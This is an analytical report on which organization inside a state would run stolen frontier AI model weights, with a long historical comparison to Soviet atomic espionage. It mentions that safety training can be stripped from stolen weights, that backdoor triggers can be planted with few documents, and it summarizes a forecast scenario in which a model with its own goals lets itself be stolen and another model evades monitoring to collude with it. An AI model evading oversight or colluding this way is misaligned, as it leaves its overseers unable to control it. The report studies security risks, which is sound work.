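# Which organization inside a state would operate stolen AI model weights

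## What does it mean to operate stolen AI weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable computers can run the model without the company that made it. That makes the weights of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, an obvious target for state espionage. Operating stolen weights means loading them onto computers, keeping the model running, and deciding who may use it and for what. The organization that does this could be the intelligence service that stole the weights, an army unit, a state-owned firm, a commercial AI company, or a new body created solely for this purpose. Which organization it is affects what the state could do with the model, and perhaps how carefully the model would be run.

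### Weights, inference and post-training

Leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, combines the results and passes the output to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a weight as the strength of the connection between two units. During training, the model makes predictions about an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. The result is a very long list of numbers. Developers of frontier models rarely publish its length, but a trillion weights at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

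Most of this happens in pre-training, when the model learns from huge amounts of text, images and other data. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Developers show it good answers to imitate, and they reward outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a math problem. This stage takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labor. When a model refuses a request, such as one for help with a weapon, it does so largely because post-training shifted its weights toward refusing.

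Inference means running the trained model. A typical language model processes the input text through all its layers, produces a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, describes deployed copies that remain unchanged across millions of requests. A stolen copy would therefore not degrade with use. It would also contain only the information the original had acquired in training by the time of the theft, unless its new owners trained it further or connected it to other sources.

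Operating stolen weights means running inference with them on computers the operator controls and deciding what the model is used for. The operator does not have to post-train the model further, but a state with its own purposes would probably want to.

### What comes with the file

*CloakLM* describes the weights as the developer's accumulated investment in a compact, executable form, which a competitor could reuse, adapt or offer to customers at negligible marginal cost. A thief does skip training, which is the expensive part, but the rest is harder than this description suggests.

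To run the weights, the operator needs serving code that matches the model's architecture (the exact arrangement of its layers) and the tokenizer, the table that turns text into numbers the model can process. If the thief took only the weights, engineers have to reconstruct both. They may be able to infer much of the architecture from the labels and dimensions of the blocks of numbers in the file, and they can borrow from public software for running other models, so a competent team could probably do it. How long it would take depends on how much the design differs from published ones. The operator also needs a lot of hardware.

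A model is only one part of the product built on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Models that carry out long tasks on their own also depend on software known as scaffolding, which lets them plan and use tools. Without these parts, an operator might find the stolen model noticeably worse than the product that motivated the theft. The operator also lacks the developer's staff, who know the model's faults and which settings spoil its output. Flaws that the developer later fixes remain in the stolen copy.

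Safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests, checks on account holders and teams that watch for misuse are part of the system around the model, so someone who steals the weights gets none of them. The stolen model will still refuse some requests, because post-training built refusals into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can undo this. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards. It is harder to teach a model dangerous material it never learned. According to the same report, removing such material from the training data held up ten times better against hostile retraining than defenses added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

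The operator's work also depends on which version the thief copied. A released version comes with the developer's post-training, including its refusals. A base model lacks the refusals, but the operator has to do the labor-intensive post-training itself.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of models whose weights are public, but potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief doesn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that a company does. This reasoning applies better to a criminal gang than to a government body, which answers to superiors and has its own reasons to stop a model from leaking secrets or wrecking a network. The government body would still have to build the controls from scratch, and whether it did would depend on its usual practices and how rushed it was.

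### Collector, keeper, operator and end user

Stealing and using a model's weights involves four roles. The collector steals the weights. The keeper holds the master copy and decides who else gets one. The operator runs the model on computers it controls and decides what the model is used for. End users send the model questions or tasks and receive the results. One organization might fill all four roles. For example, a signals intelligence agency with its own data center could steal a model, store it, run it and have its own analysts use it.

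In a very different hypothetical case, a hacking contractor breaks into a cloud provider and copies the weights of a frontier model. It delivers them to the intelligence service that hired it, where a technical bureau secures the file and logs every copy. The bureau has few chips to spare, so it passes one copy to a state-owned telecommunications company, which runs the model in a sealed-off data center and sets the rules for its use. The model's users work at a naval design institute and know it only by a code name. Of the four organizations involved, the contractor has the least say over what happens after the theft, so a prosecutor who charged only the contractor would miss the organizations that control and use the model.

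The handoff of stolen weights from collector to operator differs from handing over a stolen machine in that the weights can be copied. The victim still has its model and may not notice the theft, and the organization holding the weights can supply several operators while giving up only secrecy. More than one organization may therefore run the weights from the same theft.

A company is an operator if its engineers start the model, fix it and choose which requests to serve, even if an intelligence officer is on site. A company that supplies a building and electricity but has no access to the model and no say in its use is not an operator. Operators can usually also see what end users ask, unless someone takes steps to prevent it, so an end user with sensitive questions would have a motive to demand its own copy of the weights.

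Six kinds of organization could plausibly operate stolen weights. An intelligence service might run the model for its own analysts and hackers, and a military unit might use it for planning, targeting or cyber operations. A state-owned enterprise, such as a large defense or telecommunications group, can employ engineers on commercial terms. A private national champion, a company that the government favors as its leader in a technology, might already be training its own AI models. A research institute, whether at a university, an academy of sciences or a weapons laboratory, would bring scientists and perhaps a supercomputer. Finally, the state could create a new central project and move people and machines into it from all the others. It could also combine these options, for instance by lending a company's engineers to an army-run facility.

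### Distillation and open-weight models

A state has other ways to get hold of AI capabilities from abroad, and two of them are easy to confuse with weight theft.

In distillation, a developer prompts one model and uses its responses to train another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes this from industrial espionage and stresses that it requires no access to the weights. The first model can write training examples, supply worked reasoning for the new model to imitate, clean up data, or grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Much distillation is legitimate, as when companies make smaller versions of their own models, but some is not. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based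 firms of distilling American models on a large scale.

Training a model on another model's outputs produces a different model, with its own weights and some of the other's abilities. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones, but note that the method needs a stronger model to learn from and so cannot directly advance the frontier. Stealing the weights gives the thief the original model, including any abilities that nobody thought to prompt for.

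Distillation and weight theft also differ in which organizations can carry them out. An organization that distills a model must already be a developer of sorts, with a model to improve and people who know how to train it. It normally runs the resulting model itself, so no handoff is needed. A hacking unit can steal weights without being able to use them, and in that case someone has to decide which organization receives them.

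Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, are those whose developers publish the weights for download. Many people call them open source, but the developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves, and some attach license conditions. Bengio and colleagues emphasize that publication is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. An army that runs an open-weight model has no theft to conceal. It also gets help that a thief may lack, such as documentation and code for running the model. But open models are less capable. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models ahead of the best open ones by about a year or somewhat less. Stealing a frontier model is worthwhile only if that lead outweighs the risks and the need for secrecy, and the stolen model's lead shrinks with every new open release unless the thief steals again.

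### The public record

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. News searches up to early December 2026 turned up no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights since then, but that does not rule out an unconfirmed one.

The nearest case found is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts AI models for other businesses. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), they came in through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines and ran their own job there. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its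 Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the losses for a limited set of accounts included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang 杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, describes the incomplete models more precisely as unfinished model weights.

So outsiders did gain access to some weights, but we can learn little about states from this case. The evidence suggests that a criminal group seeking money was responsible, at least for the first break-in, and neither Claims Journal nor Yang names a government or a frontier model. Yang adds that the attackers wanted access tokens, the digital keys to AI services, which they could resell to buyers who would run models at the victims' expense. Someone who steals tokens this way doesn't operate the model, because the victim's suppliers still do the computing.

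An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, is even less like operating stolen weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The attack was unusual because an autonomous system of AI agents carried it out from start to finish.

The lack of confirmed cases is probably weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. The theft of a file can go unnoticed, a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, and a state that succeeded would want to hide it. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Specialists also take the threat seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who gave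 their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a firm that sells AI security services, and a ranking of concerns is not evidence that a theft has taken place.

There is no known operator of stolen frontier weights. We therefore have to infer who it would be from analogies, mainly what states did with other technology they stole, and from which organizations have the computers, the engineers and the standing to be given the weights.

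## What would a state want the weights for, and who have analysts said would run them?

Which organization would run stolen weights depends largely on what the state wants from them. A hacking team could do useful work with a few dozen instances of a model (separate copies running at the same time). A program to speed up AI research would need many thousands, along with engineers who know how to train models. Most analysts focus on the motives for a theft and mention the operator only in passing, so we have to infer part of their answer from the uses they describe.

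### Cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons research

Analysts mention cyber operations most often as a use for stolen weights. Andrew Lohn's 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argued that China had little reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the leading models had begun to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. One company's AI, XBow, had topped the leaderboard of a program that pays outsiders to report software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model was attracting a lot of attention from security specialists, but it was not publicly available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies hold backlogs of thousands of newly found flaws, which a thief could exploit without running a model.

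An intelligence service or a military cyber unit would be the natural operator if a state wanted the weights for cyberattacks. It already has targets, tools for staying hidden in a network and permission to attack. It may also have stolen the weights itself. A newly found flaw is useful only until someone fixes it, so there is good reason to let very few people see the model's output. The first operations could be small. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and attacked real victims using quite ordinary techniques. That attacker relied on Anthropic's models, but someone with stolen weights could do the same without the developer watching.

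An intelligence service would also be the obvious operator for analysis that it wants no outsider to see, such as translating intercepted calls or searching stolen files for names. It is less clear how much a stolen model would add, since an agency can do a lot of this work with an open-weight model. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance among the misuses of a stolen model stripped of its safeguards. Monitoring a whole population would take far more computers than analysts need, so a police data center or a state-owned telecommunications company might run the model instead.

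A weapons laboratory or state-owned defense group is probably best placed to run the model for weapons research, because it has the classified designs and test facilities. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, mentions companies' reports of models with PhD-level abilities in physics and biology, fields that matter for weapons. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that advanced models will shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Much of that work is civilian, so ordinary research institutes and companies would also have reason to use the model.

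### AI research and better domestic models

AI research is the use that most favors a leading AI company as the operator. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario offered as a forecast. In it, stealing a model called Agent-1 could increase China's research speed by nearly 50%. Its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace at which its American developer improves its algorithms. Banerjee likewise thinks a model that its developer uses only internally could be worth stealing if it greatly speeds up AI research.

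A model can suggest experiments and write the code for them, but somebody has to provide the chips and build the results into the next model. A stolen model therefore can't speed up AI development at a spy agency that isn't doing any. Similarly, in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Russian spies steal algorithmic secrets that are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project.

A state might also want to study the stolen model or distill it. According to Banerjee, a thief could learn the architecture from the weights but little else about how the developer made the model. If the developer trained it on internal documents, Banerjee adds, the thief could also try asking it for trade secrets. Distillation looks more promising. The Cipher Brief suggests that Chinese companies could transfer the abilities of an unreleased American model to smaller, cheaper ones, which would help them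 get around US chip restrictions.

Since distillation needs only a model's answers, an intelligence service or a small state facility could run the stolen model and give companies its answers as training data. The companies might not know where the data came from. Supplying one company could be enough, because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distill them from that developer's models.

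### The answer in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a national project built around a company runs the weights. China's leader decides in mid-2026 that he can no longer ignore the race for human-level AI, and begins to nationalize AI research. The companies share only ideas at first, but by the end of the year they are also sharing weights and dividing work among their data centers. The best researchers are gradually joining a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company that stands in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and secure housing for the researchers. The collective uses nearly half of China's AI computing power.

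Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies plan to steal weights from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leadership therefore has to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. In February 2027 it orders the theft of Agent-2. Using an insider's credentials, the hackers copy the 2.5-terabyte file in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent then rushes to get the model running efficiently to speed up its own research.

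In the scenario, China's researchers are good, but they have too few chips, and their weaker models are making them fall behind on algorithms. Agent-2 helps with the algorithms, and it can also do much of the tedious engineering needed to get more out of a mixture of older chips. Putting everything in one place also has security advantages. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects China to protect its unified project aggressively out of fear of American sabotage, which would make the zone a fairly safe place to keep stolen weights.

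The scenario *AI 2027* largely settles who would run the stolen weights before the theft takes place. By February 2027, nationalization has left China with one dominant AI project, which is the obvious recipient. American officials in the scenario are most interested in the hacking ability of Agent-2, the stolen model. China's own hackers would surely want a copy to run, but the account of the theft doesn't mention them keeping one. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that cyberwarfare will be one of the first AI skills to matter geopolitically.

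In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, the state's hackers again steal Agent-2 and DeepCent gets it, but this time the company fine-tunes the model for release as Deep-1. In a second theft, Agent-4, a more capable American model with goals of its own, lets the hackers steal it. DeepCent's staff give Deep-1 a copy of the new weights to learn from, and Deep-1 evades the company's monitoring and joins forces with Agent-4. DeepCent nominally operates Agent-4, but Deep-1 already handles the company's security and chooses its experiments, so the human staff have little idea what the stolen model is doing.

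Banerjee's post makes a good objection to the Deep-1 part of this story. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model or sell access to it, because being found out would hurt it diplomatically. The original developer could recognize its model, for example by typing in a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to. The objection is weaker in the scenario because China would have less left to hide after the first theft, which is "not subtle" and leads the White House to send military and intelligence staff to the American companies.

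### Lohn's mixed incentives and the case for military use

Lohn doesn't name an operator. Apart from the cyber advantage, he gives two purposes for stealing AI technology: helping China's domestic industry and undermining American markets and influence. He also thinks American companies want the most capable AI at almost any cost, whereas Chinese developers try to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many jobs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways because of industry constraints and government policy. If this is right, the main motive in *AI 2027* is weaker than the scenario assumes. China would then value stolen weights mostly for improving its own widely used models, and the companies that make those models would be the natural recipients.

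Lohn calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". China blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the American chips that the US government had recently cleared for sale. Its government worries about depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis, and about models that carry their designers' worldview or hidden triggers. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. These worries also apply to stolen weights, since a developer could have planted something in them. They give China a reason to have specialists test the model in an isolated facility first, whichever organization runs it afterwards.

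Other writers emphasize the armed forces. The Cipher Brief piece argues that China's military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones too, though it says hackers and AI developers would also benefit. Anthropic reports that the PLA is buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. It warns that a regime could field a new AI capability within weeks. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

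Even if the army is the first to benefit, another organization could run the model. In Anthropic's example, the PLA is a customer for models that companies developed. A June 2026 article in Just Security describes a similar route for distillation, in which Chinese laboratories extract abilities from American models and military-civil fusion passes them to the military and intelligence services. A company could likewise adapt a stolen model and run it for the army. The army would have a stronger case for running its own copy if it wanted to use the model for targeting or war plans.

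### Purpose, scale and centralization

These writers disagree partly because they imagine different thefts. In *AI 2027*, the leadership orders the theft of a specific model for an existing project that needs it. Hackers who found weights while looking for something else would have them before anyone had decided how to use them, and could suggest a use themselves.

Who could run the weights also depends on how many copies the work requires. Lohn's attacker used about twenty models, while OpenBrain runs 200,000 instances of its next model, Agent-3, to do research. An agency could probably run close to twenty on its own servers, but few organizations anywhere could run 200,000. Cyber operations can also be large. In the scenario, American officials are excited about thousands of instances of Agent-2 looking for weaknesses in parallel.

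The disagreement that we can check most easily is about how centralized Chinese AI is. Doubts about the prediction of nationalization appeared early. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a post about the scenario's reception, described Chinese AI development as driven mainly by private companies, with no equivalent of the Manhattan Project. By late 2026 the merger that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to begin in the middle of the year was still not visible:

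- In June, *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, called the competition among Chinese AI companies brutal.
- In September, Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, used the term "managed pluralism" for the country's approach.
- In October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with the backing of Tencent, another AI developer, as Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported.
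- New competitors were still arriving. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared three of them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build their own language models.

A secret project could exist alongside all this, and early information-sharing between companies would be hard to see from outside. The forecast's dates may also be too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. If Chinese politics followed AI progress at that rate, nationalization would begin in early 2027 instead of mid-2026. That assumption is very uncertain, and the grading didn't cover the prediction about China.

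A shortage of money could have the same effect. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." A company in that position has more to gain from stolen weights, which would spare it the cost of training, and more reason to accept a state takeover if money comes with it. A successful theft might also lead the government to create a central project like the one that exists before the theft in *AI 2027*. Without such a project, someone has to choose among rival companies, and giving the weights to only one would give it a large advantage over the rest.

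The state could also give the weights to more than one operator. A cyber unit could run a few instances to look for software flaws while a company ran many more for AI research, which would serve both of the motives in Lohn's testimony. A state has less freedom with a nuclear program, because it can copy a stolen bomb design freely but can give each kilogram of plutonium to only one laboratory. With weights, the main physical limit is chips, since every additional operator needs some of its own.

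## How did the Soviet Union route its stolen atomic secrets?

The Soviet atomic bomb is one of the best-documented cases of a state using stolen technology. Two intelligence services collected the material, and a physicist, Igor Kurchatov, assessed it and used it to guide his colleagues' work. From August 1945, both the spies and the scientists answered to a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police.

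Historians can trace the route because Russia has published hundreds of documents since the 1990s, but the record has weaknesses. David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, warned in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin (1994) that participants' memoirs suffer from selective recall and censorship, and that few participants saw more than their own part of the program. Russia is still releasing files, and TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) mentions a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on ways of enriching uranium.

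### Two closed files

The agents worked inside the British and American bomb projects. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who later worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes another, Oscar Seborer (code-named Godsend), who passed information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

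Soviet intelligence reports reached Moscow through two separate channels, state security (the NKVD, later the NKGB) and military intelligence (the GRU). *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (Zhang, 2023), a study of the published documents, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Between July and early October 1941, both services learned that Britain was working on a uranium bomb. An official named Kravchenko suggested to Beria that a committee of leading physicists investigate. Beria feared that this would cause a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally, and did nothing. A warning from Fuchs at the end of the year changed his mind. He had a report ready for Stalin by March 1942 but did not send it until 6 October.

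From May 1942, military intelligence wrote to the Academy of Sciences to ask whether foreign research on military uses of nuclear energy was genuine. The academy replied that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad and thought a wartime use unlikely. State security's files already contained the main points of the British uranium committee's reports, including estimates of the bomb's power and how much uranium it would need. In the documents Zhang cites, the two services kept their information to themselves more than they feuded openly. He concludes that keeping almost everything inside the services considerably slowed the decision to start a Soviet project.

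Two men from outside the services broke the deadlock. Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, obtained from military intelligence a captured German notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb and told Stalin about it. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the State Defense Committee, the wartime cabinet, backed him. On 28 September 1942 the committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the academy to resume research, set up a special nuclear laboratory and report by April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Days later Stalin and Molotov approved a proposal from Beria that ended the rule confining nuclear information to the intelligence services. On 27 November, more than a year after the first substantial reports, Molotov gave Kurchatov the files to analyze.

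### Kurchatov's memoranda

Kurchatov wrote his first assessment the same day. He found the Soviet Union behind Britain and the United States in every part of uranium research, and he called for a broad program staffed by the country's best scientists. The government then made him scientific director of the project. He worked from Laboratory No. 2, a new institute of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. According to Scientific Russia, the academy transferred the first ten people there in August 1943, and the laboratory appeared in documents as an "assembly shop" and uranium as "silicon".

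Kurchatov's memoranda of March 1943 dealt with the hardest part of making a bomb, getting the explosive. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, so engineers must separate out the rare uranium-235 to make a uranium bomb. Soviet scientists were planning work on several separation methods, including centrifuges, but after reading about foreign results, Kurchatov decided that the only rational method was to pass uranium gas through a barrier with very fine holes. The intelligence also described another explosive, plutonium, which forms when neutrons strike uranium-238. Soviet physicists had considered uranium-238 useless, but if a reactor could turn it into plutonium, chemists could extract the plutonium and nobody would need to separate isotopes.

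In an assessment quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov valued the stolen material because it let Soviet scientists skip "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He soon began asking for specific information. In April 1943 state security collected more details on plutonium at his request, and he checked them with his own calculations. By the summer of 1944 the spies were looking for drawings and photographs of equipment at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in California, because Kurchatov had become interested in Lawrence's method of separating uranium with magnets.

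Very few of Kurchatov's colleagues knew where his ideas came from. Holloway, as Carnegie Corporation of New York reports, found that Kurchatov would propose promising lines of research and make suggestions in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves. This gave him a reputation for brilliant guesses. His deputy Igor Golovin emphasized his scientific intuition in a biography, but Holloway attributes it to detailed knowledge of what the Americans were doing. State security was just as careful with its own papers. In October 1944 its head, Merkulov (1944), sent Beria a letter about atomic espionage that existed in only three copies. The typist left blanks for the sensitive words, and someone wrote them in by hand.

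Kurchatov received good intelligence but not the resources he needed. In September 1944 he complained to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the enormous effort abroad. For nearly three years the Soviet Union knew about the American project in detail but had only a modest project of its own.

### Beria's Special Committee

The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to reorganize the atomic project. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he signed a decree of the State Defense Committee (1945) that created a nine-member Special Committee, chaired by Beria, to supervise all work on atomic energy. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were its only physicists, and the other members were political leaders and industrial managers. The decree also set up a First Chief Directorate (also translated as First Main Directorate, and unrelated to the KGB's later foreign intelligence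 arm of that name) under the committee to run the research institutes, design offices and factories. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as munitions minister to lead the directorate. No outside organization could interfere in its work or ask for information about it without special permission.

Point 13 of the decree put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on the bomb, including that of the military service. Stalin shared the plan narrowly. According to the distribution list, Merkulov of state security and Kuznetsov of military intelligence received only point 13, so the collectors learned, at least from this document, whom to report to but not who would use their material.

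State security's Department S then sorted the reports. Pavel Sudoplatov, whose usual work was sabotage and assassination, ran it from September 1945 to October 1946. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in the Cold War International History Project bulletin, calls the department an intelligence arm of the Special Committee. Artyomov's study of why the project succeeded, *Слагаемые успеха советского атомного проекта* (Артёмов, 2020), lists a Bureau No. 2 on the committee's own staff that coordinated atomic espionage, translated the reports and did a first analysis. The department and the bureau evidently overlapped and may have been much the same office.

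With Beria in charge of both collection and use, the spies no longer kept reports from the scientists, but the scientists could hardly tell him when his spies had brought back nothing new. At the end of October 1945, Department S sent one of its staff, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, who had worked on the American project. Kurchatov and other scientists prepared the questions. Terletsky brought back 22 answers, Kurchatov evaluated them, and Beria sent everything to Stalin. Bohr had said practically nothing that was not in the Smyth Report, the official account of the American project published that August, but Kurchatov's half-page evaluation was polite. Yuri Smirnov, a veteran of the Soviet program, thinks Kurchatov had no choice, because Beria had organized the mission and was also his boss.

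### Who could overrule whom

Stalin made the final decisions on strategy and left daily management to Beria. Artyomov counts more than 1,000 government decrees on the atomic project between September 1945 and August 1949, far too many for Stalin to study in detail. Only Stalin, Beria and a handful of Beria's closest associates, including Kurchatov, had an overview of the whole project. Security officers who reported personally to Beria watched over the main sites.

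Other ministries could object, but they usually lost. In September 1948 the committee agreed to take over a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk for uranium production. The ministry building the factory had already spent 60 million rubles on it, and nobody had told its leaders about the plan beforehand.

Scientists could influence decisions but not veto them. Kapitsa, the most prominent physicist on the committee, argued that the Soviet Union would never catch up by copying. Beria, Vannikov and Kurchatov thought that an independent route would increase the risk of failure and delay success indefinitely, and Stalin agreed. In a letter to Stalin on 25 November 1945, Kapitsa also complained that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa was off the project by 21 December.

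The army had even less say. According to Zubok, it controlled the test site in August 1949 but not the bomb, and a commission that included Beria and Kurchatov gave the order to detonate. The army received its first atomic weapons only some months after Stalin died in March 1953.

### Checking, choosing and copying

Soviet physicists often used the stolen material to check their own results. By early 1944 they had calculated that a bomb would probably need only a few kilograms of nuclear explosive, which matched the intelligence. They also tested stolen results in their own laboratories before relying on them. This was sensible because some of the material, as Smirnov notes, was useless or even counterproductive.

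The stolen material also helped Soviet physicists decide what to build. In July 1943 Kurchatov listed six reactor and bomb designs that seemed feasible and deserved study. He gave priority to reactors that combined uranium with graphite or heavy water, whereas Soviet physicists had previously settled on enriched uranium and ordinary water. In mid-1944 military intelligence delivered exact drawings, test records and instrument data from the first American reactor. The physicists also learned from intelligence about implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the bomb's core. They had been studying a gun-like method, which fires one piece of nuclear explosive at another.

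The last step was to copy an American bomb. A detailed report based on information from Fuchs described the plutonium bomb that the United States had tested on 16 July 1945. Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton, the chief weapon designer, based the first Soviet bomb on it, and the bomb exploded successfully on 29 August 1949. The Soviet designers also had ideas of their own. When details of several newer American designs arrived in 1948, Kurchatov praised them but thought the bomb he was proposing was more efficient. But the 1945 design had already worked, and failure under Beria could be dangerous. Artyomov writes that the Soviet designers later produced bombs markedly better than both the first American ones and their Soviet copy.

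### How much time did the espionage save?

Intelligence veterans describe their work as a shortcut to the bomb. Khariton objected that Soviet physicists still had to do "an enormous amount of work" before they could use the stolen material. In 1994 even Russia's foreign intelligence service said espionage had played only a subsidiary role. Zhang believes the Soviet Union could have completed all the research alone, but only with far more time and resources. He does not estimate how many years this would have taken.

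*Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from the plutonium works' closed city, dates the first extraction of weapons-grade plutonium to February 1949, six months before the test. No bomb could be tested without that plutonium, so the stolen design saved very little time if Soviet designers could have had their own bomb ready by the date of the test. Intelligence probably saved more time in 1943 and 1944, when it steered the project away from unpromising reactors and separation methods. Even so, Zhang notes that a lack of uranium held back reactor work for a long time. Spies could do little about that shortage. Mines in Eastern Europe eventually supplied about 80% of the project's uranium.

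American intelligence analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb before mid-1950. They repeated this forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

### The safety record at Mayak

The project made its plutonium at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals whose first reactor started up in June 1948. Its early workers received very high doses of radiation. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, a study of the closed city where they lived, puts the average external dose at around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, compared with less than 5 in recent decades. (A gray is a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue.) The workers also inhaled plutonium, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators.

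In *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, 17% of the workers received a total of more than 1 sievert (roughly 1 gray) from external gamma rays over their careers. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, which followed 22,377 workers, records 43 who developed acute radiation sickness after short, intense exposures.

Mayak also discharged 76 million cubic meters of liquid waste, with a total radioactivity of 2.75 million curies, into the Techa River, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. About 95% of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. People downstream drank the water and cooked with it. In 1950, 23,500 people lived in 41 villages along the river, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*.

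One possible explanation is ignorance, since *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a statistical study of the Mayak workers, attributes their exposure to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials". But it also reports that external doses were substantially larger than at Hanford, the American plutonium works, and that Mayak workers inhaled far more plutonium than Americans in similar jobs. Hanford had started up four years earlier, in wartime secrecy and under army control. Its managers could not have drawn on later knowledge, though they may have known things that the Soviet managers did not. Zhang describes stolen reactor drawings, physical data and production instructions, but mentions no American rules for protecting workers. Hanford was not especially careful either, since it also released radioactive waste into its surroundings.

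Haste probably explains more, but the race to the first test was only part of that haste, since nearly all the contamination of the river came after the test. In October 1949 the government adopted a plan to produce as many bombs as possible by 1954, with a target of 153. The planners assumed that the atomic industry would get whatever it needed, regardless of the state of the rest of the economy.

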